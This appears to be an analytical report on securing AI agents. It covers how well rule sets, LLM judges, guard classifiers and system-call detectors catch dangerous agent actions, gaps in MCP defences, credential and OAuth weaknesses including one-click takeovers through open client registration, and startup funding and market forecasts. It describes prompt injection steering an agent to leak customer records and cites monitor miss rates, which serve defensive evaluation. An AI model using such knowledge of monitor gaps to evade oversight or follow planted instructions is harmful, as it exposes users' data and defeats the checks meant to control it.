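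Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether it helps to combine fixed rules with language-model judges. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, including 560 that a gate should have blocked. The rules were 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, an existing runtime product, and the judges were models from several companies.

The rules alone missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions (0.134 × 0.105). They both missed the same seven actions, or 1.3%, so their mistakes were almost independent.

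Two judges each missed 10.5% of actions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. They tended to fail on the same cases, perhaps because those cases were hard for any reader. A customer who adds a second judge may therefore gain much less than the separate scores suggest.

A product's own score is also a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rules, they missed about a fifth fewer actions, but the new catches included none of the actions that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed.

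The good result for rules needs a large qualification, because AgentTrust's developers had tuned them on part of the collection and added new rules after finding gaps in another part. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions among the remaining 189, which came from fields they weren't written for. A company that buys a standard set of rules should expect a miss rate closer to that figure until it has adapted them to its own systems.

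Judges can also hand difficult cases to a person, as one did for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang found that five conclusions depended on whether such cases counted as caught. If a company had nobody available to review a case, the agent would either wait or go ahead. Extra layers also cause more false alarms, because any one of them can interrupt harmless work.

General-purpose filters did much worse in another test. *ASEval* (2026) used two open models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, to monitor agents under attack. Depending on the agent, Qwen3Guard detected between 3.3% and 17.8% of the harmful runs, and Llama Guard 3 between 2.7% and 5.6%. Some of those detections may have come after the harm, since the researchers counted a run as detected if the filter flagged any hostile turn.

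Those tests used prepared attacks, but a real attacker can change approach after each failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found that a defence built on a text classifier eventually failed against an attacker who adapted, while a fixed check in the application's code, outside the model, held in the same test.

That result doesn't apply directly to the customer file. The researchers tested whether a model would reveal a few known secrets, which code can recognise more easily than an unwanted email. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Still, a company can use code for some decisions about email, such as checking recipients against a permitted list, and use a classifier where the list isn't enough.

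Two of Manifold's founders created LLM Guard, an open-source filter for text going into and out of models, at an earlier startup. Manifold now argues that classifying language is inherently limited and floods security teams with false alarms. That argument favours its own product, but the results for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 suggest that missed attacks are at least as serious a problem as false alarms.

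### Which attacks existing defences cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 defences with 49 kinds of attack on MCP. The defences include Lasso Security's gateway, Stacklok's ToolHive, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and the scanners from Cisco and Invariant Labs. For each attack, the paper identifies the part of the system that could stop it first and a second part that could limit the damage. For a rug pull, these are the registry and the application running the agent.

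Most of the 13 defences address poisoned tool descriptions. Far fewer protect the connection between client and server, or the part of the application that turns a model's text into actions. The researchers think firms have placed defences where tools are easy to inspect, even though attacks can't always be stopped there.

Only two of the defences, MindGuard and AIM-Guard-MCP, cover the step where the model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, which is where the sales agent makes its mistake. Gateways such as Lasso's and ToolHive limit what a misled agent can do, but according to Rostamzadeh and colleagues they don't inherently detect malicious intent.

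The researchers judged each defence by its design and ran no attacks, so "covered" means only that a product could reasonably be expected to detect or limit an attack. Their tables are also inconsistent in places, for instance on how well ToolHive covers attacks through registries, so the general pattern is more reliable than the percentages for individual products.

### What the operating system reveals

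King and colleagues did run attacks. They put an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fresh container (an isolated environment) for each session. They recorded the application's log of tool descriptions, prompts and calls, as well as system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to a network.

They compared their own detectors with two standard tools. One of them, Cisco's MCP scanner, read the tool descriptions from 1,871 sessions with MCP servers. An attack had taken effect in 731 of those sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 and 16.3% of the other 1,140, so a session it flagged was slightly less likely to contain an attack that had taken effect than one it had not flagged.

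The comparison puts the scanner at a disadvantage. The researchers ran it offline with fixed patterns and without its language-model judge. Of the 82 tampered servers, 52 had changes only in their code, which a scanner can't detect by reading descriptions. Some of the other 1,140 sessions also involved a tampered server, but the attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged a hostile description in one of those sessions, the researchers counted it as a false alarm, although a customer would have wanted the warning.

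The second tool was Falco, a free program that watches system calls on servers. Its default rules, adapted for the experiment, flagged every session, harmless or not. A program that opens a command line, reads certain system files or writes hidden temporary files is suspicious on a server, but the agent did all of these in its normal work. This supports Manifold's claim that ordinary monitoring works poorly for agents, though it doesn't show that Manifold's product does better.

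The researchers trained their own detectors on examples. One that used both kinds of evidence caught 92.2% of the working attacks and flagged 3.8% of the other sessions. It had trained on similar attacks, so the fairer test uses families of attack it had never seen. In that test, it ranked an attack above a harmless session about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best detector on unfamiliar attacks, a small language model that read only a summary of the system calls, scored 92%. Its score fell to 76% when the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained it. The experiment sent stolen data to reserved addresses that no real website uses, which may have made the attacks easier to detect. The detector would probably score below 92% against a real attacker.

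Each kind of evidence worked better against a different attack. When a tampered server copied secrets into a log, detectors scored 98% on average with system calls and 59% with the application's record, because the theft never appeared in the conversation. When instructions were hidden in a retrieved document, detectors scored 91% with the application's record and 70% with system calls. The customer file resembles the second case. The system calls would show an agent opening a file and sending data, while the application's record would contain the stranger's instruction.

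The detectors ran only after each session had ended, so they could support an investigation but wouldn't have stopped the email. The method also requires each agent to run in its own container. King and colleagues exclude agents inside code editors and desktop applications, which are common on the laptops that endpoint monitors are meant to protect.

### Products without an independent test

None of these tests covers CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian or its halt function, or the products of Runlayer, Ultra, Aurascape, Manifold, Pluto, Capsule, Rein or Kontext. The products of Lasso, Stacklok and Palo Alto Networks have been assessed for design but not for performance. Enkrypt's gateway has been tested, but only on its default settings.

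A buyer can gather some of the missing evidence by running a product in an observe mode like Kontext's. After a few weeks, the company could count how many ordinary actions the product would have blocked. No vendor can measure this for it, because each company's work is different. The company would learn little about missed attacks, since few or none may happen during the trial. It would have to stage attacks to test for those, including some in which the agent uses only tools and data it has permission to use.

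## Credentials and permissions for agents

An agent with less access can do less harm, whether or not a monitor is watching it. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent to answer customers' technical questions. It needs her mail, the company's code and its customer records, so she gives it an API key for each service, a string of characters that gives access to any program that presents it. These keys never expire, and they give access to everything she can access herself.

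Suppose an agent uses an engineer's account to access a database, and someone downloads 4,000 customer records through that account. The database's log shows only the account, so the security team can't tell whether the engineer or the agent did it. The team could cancel the account's key, but other scripts may depend on it. If the engineer leaves and nobody remembers the agent, it may keep using her access.

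Such keys end up in many places. PromptQL's *How to Automate API Authentication for AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives examples such as a Salesforce secret in a settings file, a Slack token copied from a testing tool and Snowflake login details written into a script.

### How MCP servers store keys

In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits reports that most MCP servers take their keys from command-line arguments or environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Some official servers do this, including those for Google Maps and GitLab. The AI application often keeps these settings in a file, and other programs on the machine can copy the keys if the file is stored insecurely.

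Astrix, which sells identity products for agents, had a language model read the introductory documentation of 5,205 code repositories to find out what credentials MCP servers used (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). The model classified 88% of the servers as needing credentials. About 53% of all servers used long-lived keys or tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, while the model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%.

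Astrix also reported that 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables. Under the protocol's specification, local servers should take credentials from there, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The danger depends mostly on where the application keeps the key beforehand, which the documentation may not show. About 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real server, so the sample is also smaller than the headline suggests.

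OAuth is more common on remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 30% used OAuth, 29% used static keys and 41% required no login. Most of the servers without a login that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

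### What identity products do

An identity product would first look for the engineer's keys. PYMNTS reported that Clutch's software monitors the passwords and authentication codes that agents use. In an awards entry published by The Hacker News (2026), Oasis, another identity firm, says its product maps who owns each agent, what the agent can reach and how it uses that access. If an agent has a named owner, the company can ask that person whether it is still needed, and has a reason to reassign it or shut it down when the engineer leaves.

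The next job is to replace the long-lived keys. Astrix's free MCP Secret Wrapper fetches a key from a vault, a protected store for secrets, and passes it to the server at startup. This removes the key from the configuration file, but the running server still holds it. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't reduce a key's permissions or make it expire sooner. Astrix sells a separate product, Agent Control Plane, that issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions.

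Oasis creates a temporary identity for each session. TechIntelPro describes a product that infers what the agent is trying to do, applies fixed policies and refers some requests to a person. A sample screen in Oasis Security's *Oasis Agentic* has separate columns for the agent and the "actor", presumably the person it works for. With a log like that, the security team could answer its question about the 4,000 records.

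Tracking who authorised what becomes harder when agents delegate. If the engineer's agent asked a second agent to search the code, it could hand over its own token, but the second agent would then also have access to her mail and the customer records. A safer method is token exchange, an OAuth extension in which a login service issues a new token for the second agent. The new token can permit only the code search and name both the engineer and the agent acting for her.

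Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from forwarding a client's token to another service and requires it to use a separate one. This rule alone doesn't ensure that the other service's log records the name of the engineer who made the request, because the server might use one shared account for everybody.

Short-lived tokens also make it easier to revoke access, since an administrator can stop issuing new ones and let the old ones expire. But an agent that works for days needs a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The July 2026 revision of the protocol documents how clients request refresh tokens, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Someone who steals a refresh token may get much of the access that a standing key would give. Login services must therefore regularly replace refresh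 tokens for clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop applications.

Large companies can also manage access to MCP servers centrally. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets them grant access through their existing login system, so employees don't have to approve each connection, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Administrators can then withdraw access in one place, but if they grant too much, the mistake affects every employee covered by the policy.

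Most of these methods are older than AI agents, and Oasis Security compares its controls to existing ones for administrators' accounts. A company can build some of these methods from its cloud provider's vault and login services. There is little evidence that the startups do the job better. Oasis says a large healthcare company found and replaced an exposed credential, but doesn't name the company, so buyers can't check the claim.

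### Signing in with OAuth

A remote server that supports OAuth can avoid long-lived keys. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the sign-in process, which involves the MCP client, the MCP server, the user's browser and a login service called the authorization server.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its login service.
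2. The client looks up the login service's addresses and features.
3. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies the application to the login service.
4. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the user's browser at the login service. The browser passes along a fingerprint of the secret, the MCP server's address, the permissions requested and a redirect address, where the login service should send its answer.
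5. The user logs in and approves the request. The login service sends the browser to the redirect address with a short code.
6. The client checks that the answer came from the expected login service, then exchanges the code and the one-time secret for an access token.
7. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was issued for it.

The client never receives the user's password. If the agent later needs another permission, the server can reject the call and specify the missing permission, which the client can then request from the user.

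The third step is difficult because an MCP client may connect to a server whose operator has never heard of it. With Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its name and redirect address to the login service and automatically receives an ID. An attacker can register a client the same way. The one-time secret doesn't help then, because it only stops anyone other than the client that began the sign-in from using the code, and the attacker controls that client.

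### One-click account takeovers

On 1 December 2026, Salt Labs described how attackers could have used open registration against three large online services (Salt Security, *Salt Labs Research Shows How AI Integrations at Three Major Online Services*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026), the services were a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, and had asked not to be named.

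In each case, an attacker could register an application and bring it into the service's real sign-in. Registration alone wouldn't give access to anyone's account, but each service also had a second weakness:

| Second weakness | What it allowed | Check that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty check of the redirect address | The code could go to the attacker's server | Require an exact match with the registered address |
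| Approval form that accepted requests from other websites | The attacker's page could submit the user's approval | Confirm that the request came from the service's own page |
| Earlier approval of an official AI integration | The service could apply that approval to the attacker's application | Record approval separately for each application |

If a signed-in user clicked one link, an attacker could have acted through the service's MCP integration and possibly reached business files, advertising tools or payments. "Account takeover" slightly overstates this, because the attacker would get the integration's access but not the user's password. Salt's announcement reported no actual attacks.

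Salt also recommended accepting registrations only from known clients and treating self-registered applications as untrusted. The first measure would stop the attack early but also shut out the unfamiliar clients that open registration was meant to admit. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, said MCP had changed "who gets to take part in the OAuth flow" but had created no new OAuth flaw.

Outsiders can't check findings about unnamed services, but earlier research makes them believable. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes similar attacks that the firm reported in mid-2025, including one on the payments company Square. According to Obsidian, companies keep making these mistakes because few login services support Dynamic Client Registration (27 of the 660 it tested), so many companies put an MCP server in front of their existing login. That server accepts any client but uses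 one shared client ID with the company's main login service. Once a user has approved that ID, the main service may not ask for approval again, even if the next request comes from a different client.

Square had added an approval page to its MCP server, but an attacker could approve their own application there, copy the link to the next step and send it to a victim. Square's main login service recognised the shared ID and showed the victim no prompt. A server can prevent this by using a cookie to check that the same browser completes both steps. Square's first fix instead restricted the redirect addresses of newly registered clients, so attackers could still use clients registered earlier.

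Zhou and colleagues tested 119 remote servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every server and a registration flaw in 96.6% of them. The rates are probably lower for MCP as a whole, because the researchers tested only servers with open registration and had to leave out 316 that had strict corporate access controls. They also counted letting an anonymous client register any redirect address as a flaw, which is close to what open registration means. Still, the result suggests that operators often open registration without adding the checks that make it safe.

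### What the July 2026 revision changed

The first version of MCP had no login requirements for remote servers. Revisions in March and June 2025 introduced OAuth and required each token to be issued for a particular server. The November 2025 revision recommended a new way to identify clients, Client ID Metadata Documents. On 28 July 2026, the maintainers formally deprecated the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, in favour of the new one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Login services that don't support the new method can still use the old one, and authorization remains optional.

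With a metadata document, a client's ID is the web address of a short file where the client's developer lists the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the login service fetches this file and rejects any redirect address that isn't listed. An attacker can't use a well-known application's ID to send codes to their own website unless they control the file. The login service can choose which domains to trust, and the client can use the same ID everywhere without registering each time.

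An attacker can still publish a file on their own domain, so the user's approval matters as much as before. The method also can't by itself prevent impersonation of desktop applications that receive the code on the user's machine, because another program there could be listening instead. The login service fetches an address that a stranger supplied, so its developers have to guard against the request forgery that Mohiuddin found in MCP servers.

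Obsidian tested 78 login services used with MCP and found that only 3 supported the method. It published the results in January 2026, before the July revision.

The revision also addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client sends one login service's code or credentials to another. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that an MCP client is especially exposed because it may be registered with a dozen login services at once. If a response includes the login service's name, clients must now compare it with the name they recorded at the start. They must also store each service's credentials separately.

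A flaw in the official Python SDK showed what can happen without such checks. A malicious MCP server could direct a client to the attacker's login service, and the client would send its credentials there, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). The security firm Cycode reported the flaw, and the maintainers accepted it as a fault in the SDK, which they had not done with OX Security's STDIO finding. They released a fix in September, but for two kinds of sign-in that work without a person, the update has no effect until the developer also names the expected login service. Python hides one SDK version's warning about this by default, so a company could install the update and remain exposed.

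Much of the remaining work falls on the people who run servers and login services:

- An MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other service.
- A login service must match redirect addresses exactly, and must show users the hostname that will receive the code when it accepts metadata documents.
- A server that stands in front of another company's login with a shared ID must get the user's approval for each self-registered client.

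Descope, a vendor, says the July additions formalise what mature login services already did. The failures at Salt's three services suggest that company size is a poor guide to that maturity. Small operators can leave part of the work to a hosting platform. Sohail found that 53 of the 56 reachable servers hosted by Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere.

### Can network tools see the new risks?

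Kale is only partly right in arguing that the July revision leaves more security work to developers and also creates risks that network security tools can't detect.

The best evidence for the claim is the change in how servers keep state between calls. They used to rely on a session ID in a message header, which the model did not need to read, but the revision removed these sessions. A server that needs to keep state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a handle, a string that the model returns as an ordinary tool input. Planted text could make the agent reveal its handle or use someone else's, and the call might look normal to a gateway.

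Kale treats such a handle as a valid credential, but a server can stop it from working as one. Clients that use OAuth must send a token with every request, so the server can check that the handle belongs to the token's user and reject a stranger who has stolen it. Kale's warning applies to servers that have no login or skip this check. A network tool can't easily do the check for them, because it usually has no record of which user owns which handle.

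Other changes make inspection easier. Requests to remote servers must now include their type and the name of the tool or other item in their headers, so a gateway can apply a simple rule without analysing the whole message. Each request also carries the protocol details that the two sides used to exchange once at the start. Kale's own table of changes assigns the inspection of each request to a gateway. Encryption hides all this from tools that only monitor passing traffic, as it did before July.

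Kale's other example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers show interactive pages inside an AI application. A malicious script in such a page would run on the user's machine, where a network tool couldn't monitor it. The July revision didn't create this risk, because the extension was already available early in 2026.

Better sign-in also keeps outsiders from scanning tool descriptions behind a login. A customer can still scan a server with its own account, but a registry checking thousands of servers would need an account on each.

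### When an authorised agent obeys an attacker

The engineer's company could do all this correctly and still lose its records to a prompt injection in a customer's email, because the login service would authenticate the agent and the database would accept its token.

OAuth controls what an agent may access, but it does not check whether a particular call makes sense. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* makes the same distinction. Checking individual calls requires separate rules, such as those in gateways and monitors.

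Narrow permissions would help more here than short-lived tokens, since the agent needs only seconds to send the records. If the token opened only the record of the customer who wrote the email, the attacker couldn't get anyone else's. To issue such a token, an identity product has to determine the task. Oasis says its product infers the task, but if the inference is based on what the agent has read, the attacker's email could distort it too. It would be safer to set the limits from the engineer's own request, as the research system CaMeL does.

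Even if the attack succeeded, the separate identity would let the security team see that the agent, not the engineer, had sent the records. The team could then cancel the agent's access without locking the engineer out of her own account.

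## Venture funding, revenue and the size of the market

Investors have funded every kind of product described so far, but published totals usually combine these products with other security software. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, counted $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds for AI-focused security startups in 2026 as of July, an average of less than $6 million per round. A seed round is normally a startup's first large investment, and later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on.

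The count includes companies that do not mainly protect AI, as three of the rounds Crunchbase named show. Oak, which helps companies prevent unauthorized access to their applications, raised $60 million, the largest of the three rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Identity management startup Oak launches with $60M in funding* (2026). Cylake raised $45 million to build hardware-based networks for customers such as governments, whose data is too sensitive for the cloud, according to Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups*. JetStream Security, the only one of the three that mainly protects AI, raised $34 million for software that maps which models, data and tools each agent uses, according to SecurityWeek.

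Counting only firms that protect agents gives a much smaller total. *Agentic AI Security Seed Funding* lists eight verifiable seed rounds for such firms from May 2025 to April 2026, totaling about $85 million. The largest was $18 million for Lumia Security. The list is probably incomplete, but it suggests that protecting agents received only a small part of the seed money for AI-focused security.

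AI security is taking a growing share of US cybersecurity seed deals, according to DataTribe, an investor in young cybersecurity firms that measures share by number of deals rather than dollars invested. AI security made up almost a quarter of the deals in the second quarter of 2026 (Help Net Security, *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands*, 2026). In the third quarter it made up more than a third, and most of those companies were working on ways to secure agents (Help Net Security, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, 2026). The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly in both quarters.

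### Why the totals disagree

Even estimates of total cybersecurity funding vary by source. Crunchbase counted $10.6 billion invested in security and privacy startups in the first half of 2026, according to *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026). Pinpoint Search Group, a recruitment firm that also tracks funding, counted $12.7 billion for the first three quarters, as JNS's *Made in Israel* (2026) reported. Of that, $5.26 billion came in the third quarter, leaving about $7.4 billion for the first half. Crunchbase's first-half figure is about 40% higher.

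Part of the difference probably comes from Crunchbase's wider categories. Its second-quarter total includes more than $400 million for NinjaOne, which sells software for managing a company's computers.

In Pinpoint's data, the third quarter was the strongest since 2022, and much of the money went to Israel. *Israeli cyber startups attract nearly half of all global sector funding* (Jewish News, 2026) reports that the news outlet CTech counted 26 Israeli rounds worth at least $2.425 billion and linked about 20 of them to AI agents, machine identities or AI infrastructure. But two rounds of $400 million each, for Island and Cyera, made up a third of that total. Island started with a secure web browser for businesses and Cyera with data security. Both now sell some protection for agents, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the new money will go to it.

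### The $3.6 billion list

The most widely repeated figure is $3.6 billion for ten "agentic AI security startups". It comes from Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026), which added up everything the ten firms had raised since they were founded, as of 28 March 2026. Sorting the firms by what they mainly sell gives a different impression:

| Main business | Firms | Total raised | Share |
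|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and identity management | Cyera, Saviynt | $2,780 million | 77% |
| Using AI to defend ordinary systems | Torq, 7AI, Dropzone AI, Astelia | $590 million | 16% |
| Protecting AI use or agents | Noma Security, WitnessAI, Runlayer, Helmet Security | $238 million | 7% |

The headline total also includes $375 million that Saviynt raised between 2018 and 2023, before MCP existed. The blog itself concludes that funding for the "agentic subcategory" is still in the hundreds of millions, which fits the $238 million figure far better than the headline total.

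The division isn't exact. Cyera's Agent Guardian product tracks agents' tool calls and database queries, and the company bought the identity firm Oasis in September. A fair estimate would assign some of Cyera's funding to protecting agents, but Cyera doesn't publish the amount.

Cyera has raised another $1 billion since March, in rounds of $600 million and $400 million, and Runlayer has raised about $31 million more. These rounds bring the list's total funding to about $4.6 billion. The share raised by companies that protect AI falls to about 6%, even though the amount they have raised has grown.

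The list also leaves out several firms that protect agents. Between late June and the end of September, Zenity raised $125 million, Onyx Security $113 million, Straiker $64 million and Runlayer $30 million. Their combined $332 million in about three months is more than Noma, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet had raised in total by March. Investment in protecting agents has grown fast, but the $3.6 billion total is poor evidence of that growth.

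The same blog reports that six companies announced $392 million in funding in the weeks around the March 2026 RSA Conference, a large security trade fair. Again, only part of this was for protecting agents. Oasis, which raised $120 million, controls what agents and other software can access. XBOW, which also raised $120 million, uses AI to attack its customers' systems and find weaknesses, and RunSybil does similar work. Surf AI and Qevlar AI sell agents to security teams, and Eclypsium protects firmware, the low-level software built into devices.

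### Money for MCP security

In March, Software Strategies Blog counted about $40 million in disclosed funding across four startups dedicated to MCP security. Even this small total overstates the funding for MCP security. Operant AI raised its $13.5 million in September 2024, two months before Anthropic released MCP, and turned to the protocol later. Manufact, which raised $6.3 million, sells a general platform for MCP infrastructure, so security may be only part of its business. The other two, Runlayer and Helmet, had raised $20 million between them.

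Runlayer's June round brings the blog's total to about $70 million. But Runlayer's chief executive, Andrew Berman, told Fortune that the company had expanded from MCP to agents, plugins and skills of all kinds (Lazarus, 2026, *Vinod Khosla wanted ‘every available dollar’ of Runlayer’s funding round*). If other firms do the same, "MCP security" may disappear as a funding category while customers keep buying the same protection under a broader name.

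The blog's claim of a critical funding gap rests on a weak comparison with a count of more than 17,000 MCP servers in use. The count comes from Helmet, which sells protection for these servers, and the surveys of registries found that many published servers are abandoned. A few companies running sensitive servers could be worth more to a security firm than thousands of hobby projects. The funding total also leaves out what large companies spend on adding MCP features to products they already sell.

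### Who has raised what

These are some of the main rounds for firms that protect agents:

| Date | Firm | Round | Lead or main investors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Runlayer | $11 million seed | Khosla Ventures, Felicis | MCP gateway |
| December 2025 | Helmet Security | $9 million seed | SYN Ventures | Protection for MCP connections |
| March 2026 | Onyx Security | $40 million seed and Series A | Conviction, Cyberstarts | Inventory and control of agents |
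| April 2026 | Capsule Security | $7 million seed | Lama Partners, Forgepoint Capital International | Checks inside agent software |
| June 2026 | Runlayer | $30 million Series A | Felicis | Gateway and control of agents |
| June 2026 | Straiker | $64 million Series A | Marathon, Citi Ventures, Illuminate Financial, Workday Ventures | Simulated attacks and runtime protection |
| August 2026 | Zenity | $125 million Series C | Norwest | Governance of agents |
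| October 2026 | Rein Security | $25 million Series A | Glilot Capital, Sienna Venture Capital | Runtime monitor |

Onyx had more than 70 employees when it announced its first rounds, according to Globes' *Israeli startup Onyx Security raises $40m*, and it then raised nearly three times as much within about six months. Straiker has raised $85 million in total, according to SecurityWeek's *Straiker Raises $64 Million for AI Security Platform*. Zenity (2026) named SoftBank and the venture arms of Hitachi and LG among its new investors. BriefGlance's *Capsule Security Exits Stealth to Stop Rogue AI Agents at Runtime* named Capsule's backers. Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026*, included Rein among October's early-stage deals.

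Pluto, which monitors employees' AI tools, has raised $42 million, according to SC Media's *New AI security startup Pluto raises $42 million to address enterprise risks*. Neo raised $100 million in July to find what Gerut (2026) called zombie agents inside companies, in *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents*. Tenet Security raised $6 million for a product that models an agent's likely next actions before they reach live systems, according to FinTech Global's *Tenet Security raises $6m to stop rogue AI agents*.

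Some of the investors are also possible customers or rivals. Citi Ventures belongs to a bank, and Workday Ventures belongs to a business software company. CrowdStrike's investment fund backed JetStream, although both companies sell tools for stopping agents. Such investors may know the problem well, but they can have reasons to invest besides the expected return, such as early access to a product.

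Stock-market investors have been more nervous about security companies. In February 2026, shares in CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell by more than 10% in the days after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which searches code for flaws and suggests fixes. Both mostly recovered. Clayton Petty of the venture firm Gradient Ventures told Newcomer that the threat was real but mainly affected products that test code. OX Security sells such products. The launch was a smaller threat to gateways and identity products, because a code scanner can't do their work.

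### What firms say about their revenue

A funding round shows that investors expect a company to sell a lot, but it doesn't show current sales. Pluto is unusual in disclosing its revenue. It reports more than $2 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) and more than 30 enterprise customers, which is very roughly $67,000 per customer. Pluto has raised about 20 times its yearly revenue, which is normal for a young software company whose investors are paying for growth.

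DataTribe estimates that startups now need about $3 million of such revenue to raise a strong Series A, up from an informal target of roughly $1 million a few years ago, according to Help Net Security. The median US Series A across all industries was $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, up from $13.7 million in 2025. Runlayer, Rein and Straiker all raised more than that, and Straiker raised almost four times as much. Outsiders can't tell whether their investors saw strong sales or were willing to invest before the companies had them.

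Straiker's founders wrote that its run-rate revenue had grown "by more than 15x" in less than a year (Shah and Kurupati (2026), in *Straiker Raises $64M Series A to Secure the Agentic Workforce*). They didn't give the starting or ending revenue. Run-rate revenue usually means the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so one large contract in that period can raise it sharply.

Companies of very different sizes can report the same growth multiple. A company that grew 15-fold to $3 million in revenue, DataTribe's mark for a strong Series A, started at $200,000, which is about three customers at Pluto's average. It would still be proving that it has a market. A company that grew 15-fold from $2 million would now have $30 million and be a serious business.

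According to CIO Influence, Straiker began selling in March 2025 and claimed eightfold growth in six months, but almost any firm can grow that much from its first few sales.

Rein also reports that its revenue has grown eightfold since its launch in January 2026 and that its number of customers has grown fivefold (The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A*). If both figures are right, the average customer pays about 1.6 times as much as in January. Either existing customers have bought more or new ones are larger, and both would be good signs. The figures don't show whether Rein went from two customers to ten or from 20 to 100, or how many customers will renew, since few can have reached the end of a yearly contract.

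Runlayer's chief executive declined to disclose revenue and gave usage figures instead. More than 12 of its customers are startups worth over $1 billion, including Instacart, and a large bank uses its product to monitor the AI activity of more than 100,000 employees. These figures are better evidence than a multiple because a reporter could check them with Instacart or the bank. But they don't show whether the bank is on a cheap trial or a full-price contract.

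CTech cautioned that many of the funded startups are working on similar problems, which makes it harder for each to stand out and win paying customers.

### Prices

Few sellers publish prices. Straiker says it has several six- and seven-figure contracts, so some large companies pay it far more than Pluto's average revenue of $67,000 per customer, although a contract can cover more than one year. Microsoft charges a list price of $15 per user per month, or $180 a year, for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. At that price, $67,000 would cover about 370 users for a year.

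Runlayer's bank customer would pay at least $18 million a year at Microsoft's list price, more than half of what Runlayer raised in June. The figure shows how much a startup's income depends on whether it charges per employee, per agent or per call, a detail that funding announcements almost never include. It isn't an estimate of Runlayer's revenue, because large customers rarely pay list prices and the two products differ.

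### Forecasts of the market

Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend almost $4.8 billion on securing AI in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Its forecast from August divides the market as follows:

| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million | 68.0% |
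| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million | 70.9% |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million | 67.5% |
| Total | $2,835 million | $4,783 million | 68.7% |

None of these segments is limited to agents, let alone MCP. Gateways, the closest match to what Runlayer first sold, account for only 9% of spending in 2026, and some of that probably pays for managing traffic between applications and models. "Other" is the largest segment, at nearly half the total, and Gartner didn't explain in its announcement what it contains. A startup that quotes the $4.8 billion as its own market is counting a lot of spending it can't compete for.

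The forecast excludes security products that only use AI to detect threats, according to Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture*. That largely explains why other Gartner figures are much larger. Software Strategies Blog cites a Gartner category called AI Cybersecurity, with spending of about $26 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2029. By comparison, Gartner's growth rate implies that spending on securing AI was only about $1.5 billion in 2025.

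The $172 billion makes sense only if it includes ordinary security products that have added AI features. Morgan Stanley expects the entire cybersecurity market to reach $250 billion in 2029, according to Notable Capital (2026), a venture firm. More than two-thirds of all security spending would therefore have to count as AI security. A company that keeps buying the same endpoint product could have its spending moved into that category because the vendor added a language model.

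A third Gartner figure, $201.9 billion in 2026, is for agentic AI itself. It measures what companies spend on agents, not on protecting them.

Fortune's article on Runlayer includes even less plausible figures. Lazarus puts the market for agentic AI security at $55 billion in 2026 and $888 billion in 2035, without naming a source. The first figure is 19 times Gartner's estimate for securing all kinds of AI. The second is more than three times the $247.5 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on information security this year, according to Software Strategies Blog.

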